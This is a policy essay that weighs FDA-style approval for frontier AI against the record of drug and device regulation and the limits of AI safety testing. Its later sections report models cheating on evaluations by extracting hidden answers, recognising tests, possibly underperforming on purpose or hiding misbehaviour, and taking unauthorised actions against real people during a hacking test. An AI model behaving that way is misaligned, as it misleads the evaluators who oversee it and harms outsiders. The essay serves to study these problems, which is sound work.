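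Insurers often estimate total losses by multiplying how often an event happens by its average cost. Carpenter points out that estimating the cost "requires knowing something about what could go wrong". Past experience is a poor guide to this, because people tend to assume that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that could happen. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators ran stress tests that didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Testers who probe AI models for dangerous behaviour likewise look mostly for dangers they have already thought of. But Carpenter and Ezell also warn that being able to imagine the end of the world doesn't justify the strictest possible rule, and that any such scenario should allow for how people would respond.

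A third difference is that AI risks can spread. A bad drug mainly hurts the people who take it, but a dangerous model in one country can cause damage in another where regulators never approved it. Strict rules may also push developers towards countries with weaker ones. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common international standards would matter far more for AI than for drugs.

Enforcement may also be harder for AI than for drugs. A company can hardly sell a new medicine in secret, partly because insurers generally pay only for products they recognise. No such system exists for AI, and developers have reasons to withhold information about their models. As an example of the staff that oversight can require, US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

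### Why approval might still work

Some of these obstacles are smaller for frontier models than for AI in general. Training a frontier model takes so much money and computing power that only a few companies may be able to do it, and they need large data centres. An agency can monitor a few large firms more easily than thousands of small ones, and data centre owners could help detect unreported training runs. This advantage and the exemption for small developers both depend on high training costs, so both would weaken if training became cheap.

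Regulators can also learn as they go. US drug officials were developing ways to judge whether medicines worked before Congress required such proof in 1962. They later began approving some drugs on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, without waiting to see whether patients lived longer. Carpenter wonders whether jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, could similarly serve as an early measure of larger dangers, though nobody would want to confirm this by waiting for a catastrophe.

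Europe's experience gives some reason to doubt that countries with lax rules always win. European drug regulators long accepted weaker evidence than the FDA did, but they gradually moved towards the American standard, and many observers now consider them stricter. Carpenter also expects that governments could reverse early AI rules more easily than drug rules, because laboratories and professions have not yet organized themselves around the AI rules. He calls for research to test this, and a critic could reply that an approval regime would itself lead laboratories and professions to organize around it.

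One economic argument for mandatory testing is that labs have too little reason to research how to detect dangerous capabilities and publish what they learn. The lab that does the research pays for it, but every other lab can use the result. If the lab finds a danger in its own model, publishing the finding may also cost it sales. Economists call this kind of knowledge a public good, because one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. Requiring firms to test more than they would choose to can supply some of the missing knowledge.

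The formula should include this benefit. If each review produced information worth $100 million to other developers and the public, the break-even harm in the four-week, 1 percent case would fall from $164 billion to $144 billion. But the information has to reach the people who can use it. Carpenter and Ezell note that even in medicine, companies leave many important trials unreported. A law could also require tests and publication without giving anyone the power to refuse a release. The argument for adding that power is that it gives firms a reason to take the tests seriously.

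Ball thinks developers learn more by releasing models, because they can't work out good safeguards "in a vacuum" and need to see how large numbers of people use a model. That is convincing for safeguards that block too many harmless requests, since users will complain and the developer can adjust them. It is much less convincing for a flaw that could help someone start an epidemic, because the first useful evidence of the flaw might be the epidemic itself. Carpenter and Ezell admit that their own hope of learning through gradual regulation has the same weakness, since the worst harms could come before regulators have learned enough to prevent them, and could leave conditions that are hard to escape.

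## What drug and device approval has cost in practice

In 1962 Congress required drug companies to prove that new medicines were effective as well as safe. Within a few years, the number of new medicines reaching American patients fell by more than half. People who warn that requiring approval would slow AI often have this decline in mind, though economists still disagree about how much of it the law caused.

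### The 1962 law and the fall in new drugs

The 1962 law also gave the FDA control over trials on people. Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling a drug 60 days after applying unless the agency objected, though officials could extend that to 180 days. This was something like an emergency power to block drugs. The 1962 law replaced it with full licensing, so a company had to wait for the agency's approval, however long it took.

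Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted drugs whose active ingredient nobody had sold before. Companies introduced 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the 1962 law, he fitted an equation to the years 1948 to 1962 that predicted new drugs from the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already introduced. The equation fit those years well, including a fall from 63 new drugs in 1959 to 27 just before the law. It predicted 41 a year after 1962, about 25 more than companies introduced, and Peltzman attributed the whole gap to the law.

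Peltzman then asked whether the missing drugs were worth having. He reasoned that if advertising had fooled doctors before 1962, they would have dropped the useless drugs as they learned more, and new drugs would have lost sales over their first few years. Sales hardly fell. Drugs introduced between 1960 and 1962 held 8.3 percent of the prescriptions in their categories both one year and four years after launch. Peltzman estimated that patients wasted $0.4 million on disappointing drugs in the first year, compared with $43 million of benefit beyond what they paid. He put the law's net cost to patients at $330 million to $400 million a year, roughly equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions, and warned readers to treat these figures as orders of magnitude.

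Peltzman also compared his results with expert opinion, and one comparison fits his argument poorly. The American Medical Association judged 8 of 80 drugs from 1960 to 1962 to be ineffective or unproven, compared with 2 of 94 from 1964 to 1970. Peltzman replied that the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. He added that, even on an exaggerated estimate, waste used up about a third of the benefit from new drugs in both periods.

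The main objection to his study is that its equation accounted only for demand for drugs, so anything else that made drugs harder to develop after 1962 would look like an effect of the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas raised this objection in 1978 in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. Chemists might have found the easy drugs in the 1950s. Better toxicology gave companies more tests to run, which they might have run without the law to avoid lawsuits. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and manufacturers. The economist Stanley Lebergott told senators that even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing", thalidomide would have cut the number of adventurous drugs.

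Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain to separate these causes. British companies had access to the same science, and thalidomide had harmed many more children there. But from 1963 Britain reviewed new drugs only for safety, and it did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971.

| Period | US: new drugs per $100 million of research | Britain: new drugs per $100 million of research |
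|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 23.2 | 40.8 |
| 1962–66 | 5.4 | 23.2 |
| 1966–70 | 3.9 | 14.4 |
| 1970–74 | 2.9 | 6.1 |

The table counts drugs that each country's own laboratories discovered, with spending in 1963 dollars. By the late 1960s, research productivity had fallen about threefold in Britain and sixfold in the United States. So drugs were getting harder to develop even without the American law, which seems to have roughly doubled the decline. Grabowski and colleagues estimated statistically that the law raised the cost of each new drug 1.8-fold to 2.3-fold, more than a third of the total increase over the decade. British productivity then dropped by more than half around the time Britain introduced its own effectiveness rule.

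The British data cover only two years before 1962, too few for a strong comparison. American rules may also have discouraged British companies that hoped to sell in the United States, in which case the true effect was larger. Still, a doubling is a large effect, and it is easier to defend than Peltzman's conclusion that the law explains everything.

Some of the extra cost came from the evidence the agency wanted. Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a new product in 1938, 430 pages for one in 1958, and about 72,000 pages for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968. Average FDA approval times also grew, from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967, according to the admittedly crude data that Grabowski and colleagues used.

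### The drugs that reached Britain first

The pharmacologist William Wardell could identify the drugs Americans were missing, which Peltzman could not. Wardell (1973), in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, found that between 1962 and 1971 nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. Of the drugs that reached both countries at different times, about twice as many reached Britain first. Critics called this the "drug lag".

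The sleeping pill nitrazepam reached the United States five years after Britain. Wardell estimated that more than 3,700 Americans may have died in the meantime because they took less safe drugs, according to an Econlib encyclopedia entry. His estimate depends on how many patients would have switched to nitrazepam, which nobody could observe.

At Senate hearings in 1973, FDA officials denied that any treatable condition could be treated better abroad, and Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged Peltzman to name one important drug that Americans lacked. Peltzman, who repeatedly said he was not a pharmacologist, mentioned two British heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol. In 1974 the head of the FDA's drug bureau retracted the denial. He conceded that some foreign drugs were safer, more effective or more convenient, and said that American legal standards made any lag inevitable.

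Practolol turned out to be a bad example of a beneficial drug delayed by U.S. approval, because it damaged the eyes of some British patients and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Americans avoided that harm because of the same delay that kept better drugs from them.

Some of the lag came from how the FDA was run rather than from the law. Between 1968 and 1972 the agency approved no new heart or circulation drugs, and staff told Seidman that one official with the power to block approvals distrusted everything the companies told him. It approved no new blood-pressure drugs from 1963 to 1973, according to the Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*. Once managers began to remove such bottlenecks, Wardell told Congress that the agency had "improved markedly". An approval system lets one cautious reviewer block new drugs in a whole field of medicine, and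 outsiders may not notice for years.

Removing the bottlenecks was also politically risky. Alexander Schmidt, then the FDA's commissioner, said the agency could not find a single congressional hearing in its history about a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count. That fits the economic account of why officials delay. When managers did speed up approvals, eleven FDA scientists complained to Congress that their superiors harassed them for questioning a drug's safety. A federal investigation in 1977 found that managers had sidelined reviewers who took an adversarial view of the industry, and had sometimes done so unlawfully. It also found that the managers had acted on their own beliefs and that the industry did not control the agency.

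For 1977 to 1987, *The drug lag* counted 70 drugs available only in Britain and 54 available only in the United States, a far smaller imbalance than Wardell had found. But the average wait stayed at 1.9 years throughout the last ten years of that period. *The drug lag issue*, a 1992 review of the research, found that most studies also reported long delays in Sweden and Norway.

### Thalidomide, and drugs that do not work

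Supporters of approval usually respond to these studies by citing thalidomide. The case is strong evidence for requiring permission before sale, but weaker evidence for the 1962 law. Frances Kelsey held the drug back under the 1938 law, which let the FDA demand proof of safety but not of effectiveness. The Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* adds that the agency was still reviewing the drug when its effects became known, and quotes two drug researchers who believe even the 1962 rules would not have kept it off the market.

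That may be right about the animal tests of the time. But the company bore the burden of proof, so Kelsey could withhold approval without such a test. The delay protected American children partly because doctors in other countries, where the drug was already in use, discovered the birth defects in the meantime.

Before 1962, companies could distribute unapproved drugs for "investigation" with almost no supervision. Seidman reports that doctors in the United States received over 2.5 million thalidomide tablets this way and gave the drug to about 20,000 patients, 624 of whom were reported to be pregnant. Ten babies were born with deformities. The doctors had no legal duty to say that the drug was experimental. The 1962 law closed this gap by bringing trials under FDA control. An AI law that covered only public release would leave a similar gap.

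The evidence for requiring proof of effectiveness is less well known. After 1962, the FDA and the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the drugs already on the market. By 1984, the FDA had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Peltzman had concluded that little money was wasted on ineffective drugs, but he looked mainly at new active ingredients, while the review also covered products that combined older ones. He acknowledged that medical experts were much more critical of combinations.

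Peltzman's method also assumes that doctors find out within about four years whether a drug works, but sometimes they can't. In the 1980s many doctors gave encainide or flecainide to people who had survived a heart attack, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats that often come before sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared the drugs with a placebo. In its 1989 results, after about ten months, 7.7 percent of the patients on the drugs had died, compared with 3.0 percent of those on the placebo. Many heart patients die anyway, so a doctor treating a few dozen of them could not have seen the difference, and sales of a drug like that could hold steady for years. The controlled trial revealed the danger after the FDA had already approved both drugs for some patients.

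Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated that the right amount of proof for a drug varies widely by disease. Under the usual standard, about 2.5 percent of useless drugs would pass a trial by luck. By their calculation, regulators should tolerate a rate of roughly 24 to 28 percent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, but only 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. These figures depend on how they weighed side effects against untreated disease. A drug reviewer can adjust the standard to the disease, which is not an option for an AI model with no stated use.

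### What it costs to develop a drug

A 1985 Cato Institute article put the cost of developing a new drug at $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times the cost in the early 1960s. The most often quoted figure today, $2.6 billion, comes from *Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2016). DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen collected confidential data from ten companies on 106 drugs.

Most of the estimated $2.6 billion cost of each approved drug comes from failed candidates and the cost of capital. The average candidate that entered human testing cost about $114 million in trials, but only about 12 percent of candidates won approval, so trial costs came to about $965 million for each success. Laboratory and animal work added $430 million, for a total of about $1.4 billion. The remaining $1.2 billion is the cost of capital, meaning the return investors could have earned elsewhere during the years before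 approval. DiMasi and colleagues set that return at 10.5 percent a year, so a dollar spent ten years before approval counts as $2.71.

Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020), in *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine to Market*, used companies' public accounts to estimate the cost of developing a drug. They found usable data for 63 of the 355 drugs the FDA approved from 2009 to 2018. They initially reported a mean of $1.3 billion per drug and a median of about $1 billion, including the cost of failures and the cost of capital.

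Much of the gap comes from differences in the samples. Large companies supplied most of DiMasi and colleagues' data, while Wouters and colleagues relied heavily on small companies, whose spending on a single drug is easier to find in their accounts. Small companies also develop many drugs for rare diseases, whose trials need fewer patients. Outsiders cannot check DiMasi and colleagues' data, which are confidential, and DiMasi's research centre at Tufts University takes money from the drug industry. The public data that Wouters and colleagues used cover fewer than one approved drug in five.

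Neither study measures what regulation costs. A company with no regulator would still test its drugs to satisfy doctors and insurers and avoid lawsuits. Regulation would account for about half the cost of a drug if Grabowski and colleagues' estimate from the 1960s still held, but nobody has shown that it does.

### Paying for faster reviews

A 1992 law set review deadlines for the FDA and let it charge companies fees, which it used to hire reviewers. The median approval time for a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to the US General Accounting Office. The law did not change the standard of proof, so a good part of the earlier wait had come from a shortage of staff.

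Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that this faster access was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. To estimate the harm, they looked at drugs that companies submitted under the new system and that later left the market for safety reasons. On extreme assumptions, those drugs caused the loss of 56,000 years of life. Even the lowest estimate of the gain is more than twice the highest estimate of the loss. The gain is less certain than the loss because the study inferred it from drug sales. Like Peltzman's work, the study assumes that doctors and patients know what a drug is worth.

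The deadlines may also have led to safety problems. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, and his colleagues Zucker and Avorn found that approvals bunched in the two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in those two months had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. They also received serious new warnings more often.

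Reviewers who are short of time may resolve their doubts in the drug's favour. Alternatively, difficult drugs may take longer to review and so come up against the deadline more often, in which case the deadline itself did no harm. The study gives reason to be wary of deadlines but is a weak measure of their effect, because safety withdrawals are so rare that the true ratio could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.3 to about 28, and FDA officials disputed the data.

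Deadlines matter for AI because several proposals depend on them. OpenAI's June plan would let a developer release its model if CAISI ran out of time, so a rushed evaluator could let the deadline pass. An FDA reviewer near a deadline, by contrast, has to sign something, and the public takes a signature to mean that the product passed.

### Medical devices

The FDA also regulates medical devices, from toothbrushes to pacemakers, in three classes. Makers of most low-risk devices only have to register them and follow general rules. The maker of a medium-risk device usually has to show that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale (the 510(k) route). High-risk devices need full approval, generally with trials on people. The Cato Institute's *AI and Health Care*, which argues for lighter rules, puts the cost at a few hundred thousand dollars for the simplest medical software and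 tens of millions for a complex high-risk device.

The classes let researchers compare strict and light rules within one agency. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first company in a new category of high-risk device waited 34 percent longer for approval, about 7.2 extra months, than the companies that followed it. Stern estimated that such a delay adds at least 7 percent to the cost of bringing the device to market. Small companies were less likely to be the first in a new category.

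Stern found little sign that the delay came from the difficulty of judging a new kind of device. Approval times had almost no relation to how novel the technology was, but they fell once the FDA published guidelines on what evidence it wanted. Much of the wait apparently came from companies and reviewers working out what an application should contain. This supports Dean Ball's complaint about the 2026 executive order, that nobody could say what a company had to prove. It also suggests that regulators could shorten the wait by publishing such guidelines, while still requiring a licence.

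Parker Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators* compares device types that the FDA moved to a less strictly regulated class with similar types that it did not. Companies patented more and introduced more devices in the deregulated types, with the largest increases among small and inexperienced firms. Prices of the related procedures fell. Deaths and serious injuries from faulty devices did not measurably rise, and for some types they fell. Rogers thinks companies took more care because lighter regulation left them more open to lawsuits.

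Rogers's study is the best evidence that approval can cost a great deal and add little safety. But the FDA presumably chose to move devices to lighter regulation that it already understood and considered safe, so the result does not show what would happen if it stopped reviewing the devices that worry it most. His explanation also holds only if victims can identify the faulty product and the manufacturer can pay, which is plausible for a broken hip implant but much less so for an epidemic.

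The FDA already regulates many AI products as medical devices. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (Shermatov, Robin and Geuna, 2026) counts 1,247 AI-enabled devices on the agency's list, retrieved in December 2025. Most were for radiology, and about 94 percent came through the 510(k) route. So the FDA can clear AI products in large numbers, but nearly all of them did a specific job and resembled something already on sale. A frontier model could use such a route only if the regulator treated it as a variation on its predecessor, even though the capabilities that make a review worthwhile are the ones its predecessor lacked.

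Device regulation, unlike drug approval, also has to deal with software that keeps changing. The FDA now lets makers of AI devices get a plan for future updates cleared in advance. Cato welcomes this, but argues that the rules still push companies towards less useful products. Its example is ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records to OpenAI's chatbot. Cato says OpenAI kept the product within an exemption for general wellness software and gave up on more ambitious medical uses. Cato infers this from the product's design and offers no statement from OpenAI about its reasons.

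### Which findings apply to AI

Most of the time and money in drug development goes into testing, especially human trials, and comparatively little goes into the FDA's review. In DiMasi and colleagues' data, a successful drug took about eight years from its first human test to approval, and the FDA had the application for only about 16 months of that time. The fee for a full application passed $4 million in 2024, about 0.3 percent of the $1.4 billion that companies spent per approved drug. Drug trials are slow because researchers have to recruit and treat patients, then wait to see whether they recover. An AI agency that accepted tests on the model alone would avoid most of that delay.

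The cost of capital would also shrink. At the 10.5 percent annual rate that both cost studies use, a 30-day hold adds about 0.8 percent to what a developer has already spent, and a three-month hold adds about 2.5 percent. These figures leave out lost sales, which are the larger worry for a product with a short life. Applying the $2.6 billion figure, or Peltzman's estimate of what patients lost, to a frontier model would therefore be misleading.

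The findings about how agencies behave are more likely to carry over to AI, because they don't depend on chemistry. An AI regulator could run short of staff, as the FDA did before 1992, or give one official the power to block a whole category. The first developer to apply would probably wait longest while everyone worked out what the application should contain. The amount of evidence required could also grow, as Parke-Davis's 72,000 pages suggest, so a review that takes 30 days in the first year could take longer by the tenth. If officials began to ask for studies of how a model affects its users, AI review would include the slowest and most expensive part of drug approval.

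The benefits of drug approval do not automatically carry over to AI either. A controlled trial can show that a heart drug kills patients even when their doctors can't tell, because researchers can count deaths and test the same drug that patients will take. An AI regulator would need tests that predict a model's behaviour in use about as reliably as trials predict a drug's effects. Without them, it could cause delays like the FDA's while protecting almost nobody.

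## What tests of AI models can establish, and how long they take

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the government might let companies release powerful AI models only once the models had been "proven safe — just like an FDA drug" (Goldman, 2026, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). Drug companies meet that standard by measuring what happens to patients. AI testers mostly measure what a model can do in an artificial setting, and someone then has to judge what the result means outside that setting.

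### How testers look for a dangerous skill

Suppose officials worry that a model could attack computer networks. Testers write tasks that require this skill, connect the model to software that lets it run commands, and tell it the goal. They limit the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, that it can use. Because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, they run each task several times and report how often it succeeded or how far it got.

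UK AISI began in 2023 by questioning models in a chat window. It moved on to "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve something hidden there, and then to "cyber ranges", simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

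The test range had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but that nobody could say whether it could attack a well-defended one, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

Failures can be just as hard to interpret. Mythos Preview did not finish another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. But it got stuck on the part of the network with office computers, so the result provided little evidence about how skilled it is with industrial systems.

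### One model, two scores

A model's test score can depend heavily on the harness, the supporting software that connects the model to a task. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark for comparing models. The benchmark is a fixed set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out, and it doesn't measure danger.

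ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the gap. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The higher score cost about $19,000 to get, and the lower one about $26,000. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none". OpenAI had already found a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the title of its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) indicates.

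Both of Astra's scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and the other harness to see what a model can do with features its developer designed. But if a law refused a licence to any model that scored above 80 percent on a test of a dangerous skill, a model with Astra's pattern of results would be licensed if tested in one harness and refused if tested in the other.

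A regulator worried about misuse would want to know the best score that anyone could get from a model after release, including people who build their own harness, but testers can only estimate that. Developers want high scores when they advertise a model, but they would want low ones when applying for a licence under a capability limit. The agency would therefore have to look for the strongest set-up itself instead of relying on the applicant's.

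The token budget raises the same problem. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its ranges, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. For its shorter tasks, the institute caps the budget at 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under that cap, and solved the sixth every time without it. A legal threshold would have to specify a budget, and an attacker with more money could exceed it.

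### Which version the agency tested

After its first report on Mythos Preview, UK AISI received a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development, under the same product name. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A regulator that had tested the first checkpoint and licensed "Claude Mythos Preview" would have approved a weaker model than the one its developer later had.

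Some of the difference on The Last Ones could be luck. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, ten attempts with each would still produce a gap of at least three successes about a quarter of the time. The result on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. But testers would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a 30 percent success rate from a 60 percent one. At 100 million tokens an attempt, testing on one range could take 4 billion tokens per checkpoint.

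Comparisons between companies' models also depend on which version is tested. Epoch AI describes sceptics who argued that people should worry less about Mythos Preview because GPT-5.5 matched it on several cyber benchmarks and caused no catastrophe. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, the same score as the first Mythos Preview checkpoint and half the score of the second.

An agency can identify the product precisely by licensing one checkpoint with one harness, but the approval then covers only that combination. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and proposes that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they change. That is sensible for an auditor's report, but if a licence lapsed the same way, a routine software update could make the product illegal to sell.

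### When the scoring rule decides the answer

Even with a fixed model and harness, testers have to decide what counts as success. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, faced this problem when measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its usual harness. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

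METR calculated the result in three ways. The last column of the table applies an invented legal limit of 40 hours, one working week.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range | Result under a 40-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Pass |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Fail |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | No reliable range | Fail |

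METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if the aim is to measure how well a model does the assigned work. A regulator concerned about hacking might reasonably disagree, since finding a way into files the testers meant to hide is close to the skill it wants to detect. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, which may change the result.

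Uncertainty this large is unusual, but METR's ordinary measurements are imprecise too. It estimated 162 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. If a legal limit had fallen anywhere in that nearly fivefold range, the agency would have been unsure whether the model exceeded it.

Outsiders can argue about METR's choices because METR explains them. Under Executive Order 14409, however, the US government measures models' cyber skills against a classified threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Still, secrecy is useful because a developer could train a model to do well or badly on a published test. Semafor suspects that officials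 have little to keep secret yet, and reports that few people expect anyone to be able to certify a model as truly safe.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and recognize when someone is evaluating them (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Testers then have to guess how the model would behave in ordinary use.

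The possibility that a model can recognise a test weakens tests of its behaviour more than tests of its skill. A model that finishes a 32-step attack has shown that it can, even if it recognised the exercise, but good behaviour may show only that the model recognised it was being tested. Failure on a skill test is also ambiguous if a model could underperform on purpose, and under a capability limit a model would get its licence by failing.

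METR found some comfort in GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misbehaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. An agency that only compared rates of bad behaviour would prefer the future model. Determining whether the model behaved better or just hid its misbehaviour would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which testers do not get in an ordinary evaluation before release.

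### The nearest thing to a clinical trial

Tests on the model alone also leave out the people who would use it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners do dangerous laboratory work. The 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The developers' safety filters were off, and the people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

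Over eight weeks, 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that combined all the tasks, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with AI (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62).

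The models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, yet participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices could not easily spot these errors. An agency that relied on written tests might therefore have refused to approve a model that gave novices little practical help.

But the trial did not prove the models harmless. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual sample-size formula, raising that chance to 80 percent would take around 600 participants.

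A licensing decision based on this trial would therefore depend on who had the burden of proof. If officials had to show that AI helped novices, they would have failed, and the trial would support approval. An FDA-style rule might instead require the developer to show that its model did not double a novice's chance of success. The trial would then support refusal, because the plausible range of effects extends well past a doubling.

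The trial would also support a decision about old models. It ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and participants could use GPT-5 only from 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 only from 18 August. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, the three companies whose models they used had released at least seven newer leading models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

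A regulator could require results sooner than six months after a trial ended, but the laboratory work alone takes eight weeks, more than half of the 14 weeks between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. A developer would also need time to recruit volunteers and get ethical approval. Running such a trial every year or two would be more practical than requiring one for every release. It could show how far the quick written tests overstate or understate the danger, though any correction to those tests would be based on models that people had largely stopped using.

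### How long testers actually get

Current tests before release are much shorter. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the newsletter writer miclchen, compiles durations from the reports that developers publish with their models. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before its release on 5 February 2026, and CAISI had one week. Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, received a first version on 24 January and a second on 26 January. It gave no formal assessment, because developing the experiments it needed would have taken too long. A voluntary tester can decline to give an assessment, but a licensing agency would have to approve the model, refuse it or delay its release until testing was finished.

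Google gave outside testers "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024. Axios reports that testers now sometimes get days rather than weeks. Testers often share a single connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limits, so they can't run large evaluations in time. Harder tests also use more computing power, which is making some of them too expensive to build.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed so testers can measure the models' underlying capabilities. The number of evaluations shows that government testing can coexist with frequent releases, and supporters can fairly cite it against predictions that any testing would halt the industry.

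It is weaker evidence about mandatory approval. NIST does not say how long the evaluations took or whether any of them delayed a release. In a voluntary scheme, the developer usually sets the launch date and the testers do what they can before then. UK AISI got three days with Claude Opus 4.6, which may be much less time than a sound decision would need.

Staff and money also limit testing. The think tank IFP puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and considers it too small. At an assumed $250,000 a person, the whole budget would employ only 60 people and leave nothing for computing. The FDA's budget is several hundred times as large, though the FDA oversees far more products. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that an enlarged CAISI, able to evaluate models for catastrophic risks, would need $67 million to $155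 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. Those are small sums for the US government, so lack of money is a reason not to begin licensing now but a poor argument against ever doing it. More money would pay for more attempts and better ranges, but lawmakers or regulators would still have to decide which harness and scoring rule the law should use.

### What a crude test can still catch

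Supporters of approval can reply that a test doesn't have to be precise to be useful. METR could not give GPT-5.6 Sol a reliable score, but it concluded from the long-term trend and other test results OpenAI shared that the model would not fully automate AI research. It also warned that the public should not treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight, partly because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that drew on confidential information.

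Even imperfect tests can detect large changes in what models can do. Before April 2025, no model could complete UK AISI's expert-level hacking challenges. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 percent of them. No plausible choice of harness or scoring rule would make the results look alike, and an official could see that the newer model deserved a closer look without knowing the exact figure.

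Repeated tests can also reveal dangerous behaviour that happens fairly often. UK AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people or organisations. There were 19 such actions in total, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the test had put outsiders at risk, so a law requiring more testing would also need rules for testers.

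Rare behaviour is much harder to find. If each run had an 8 percent chance of going wrong, a tester who made ten runs would miss the problem about 43 percent of the time. Even 122 runs without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 2.5 percent. At that rate, a model that did a million such tasks a day would fail 25,000 times daily. Rob van der Veer, an AI security specialist whom Goldman quotes, thinks vetting can expose obvious weaknesses but advises companies to design their systems assuming the model can still fail.

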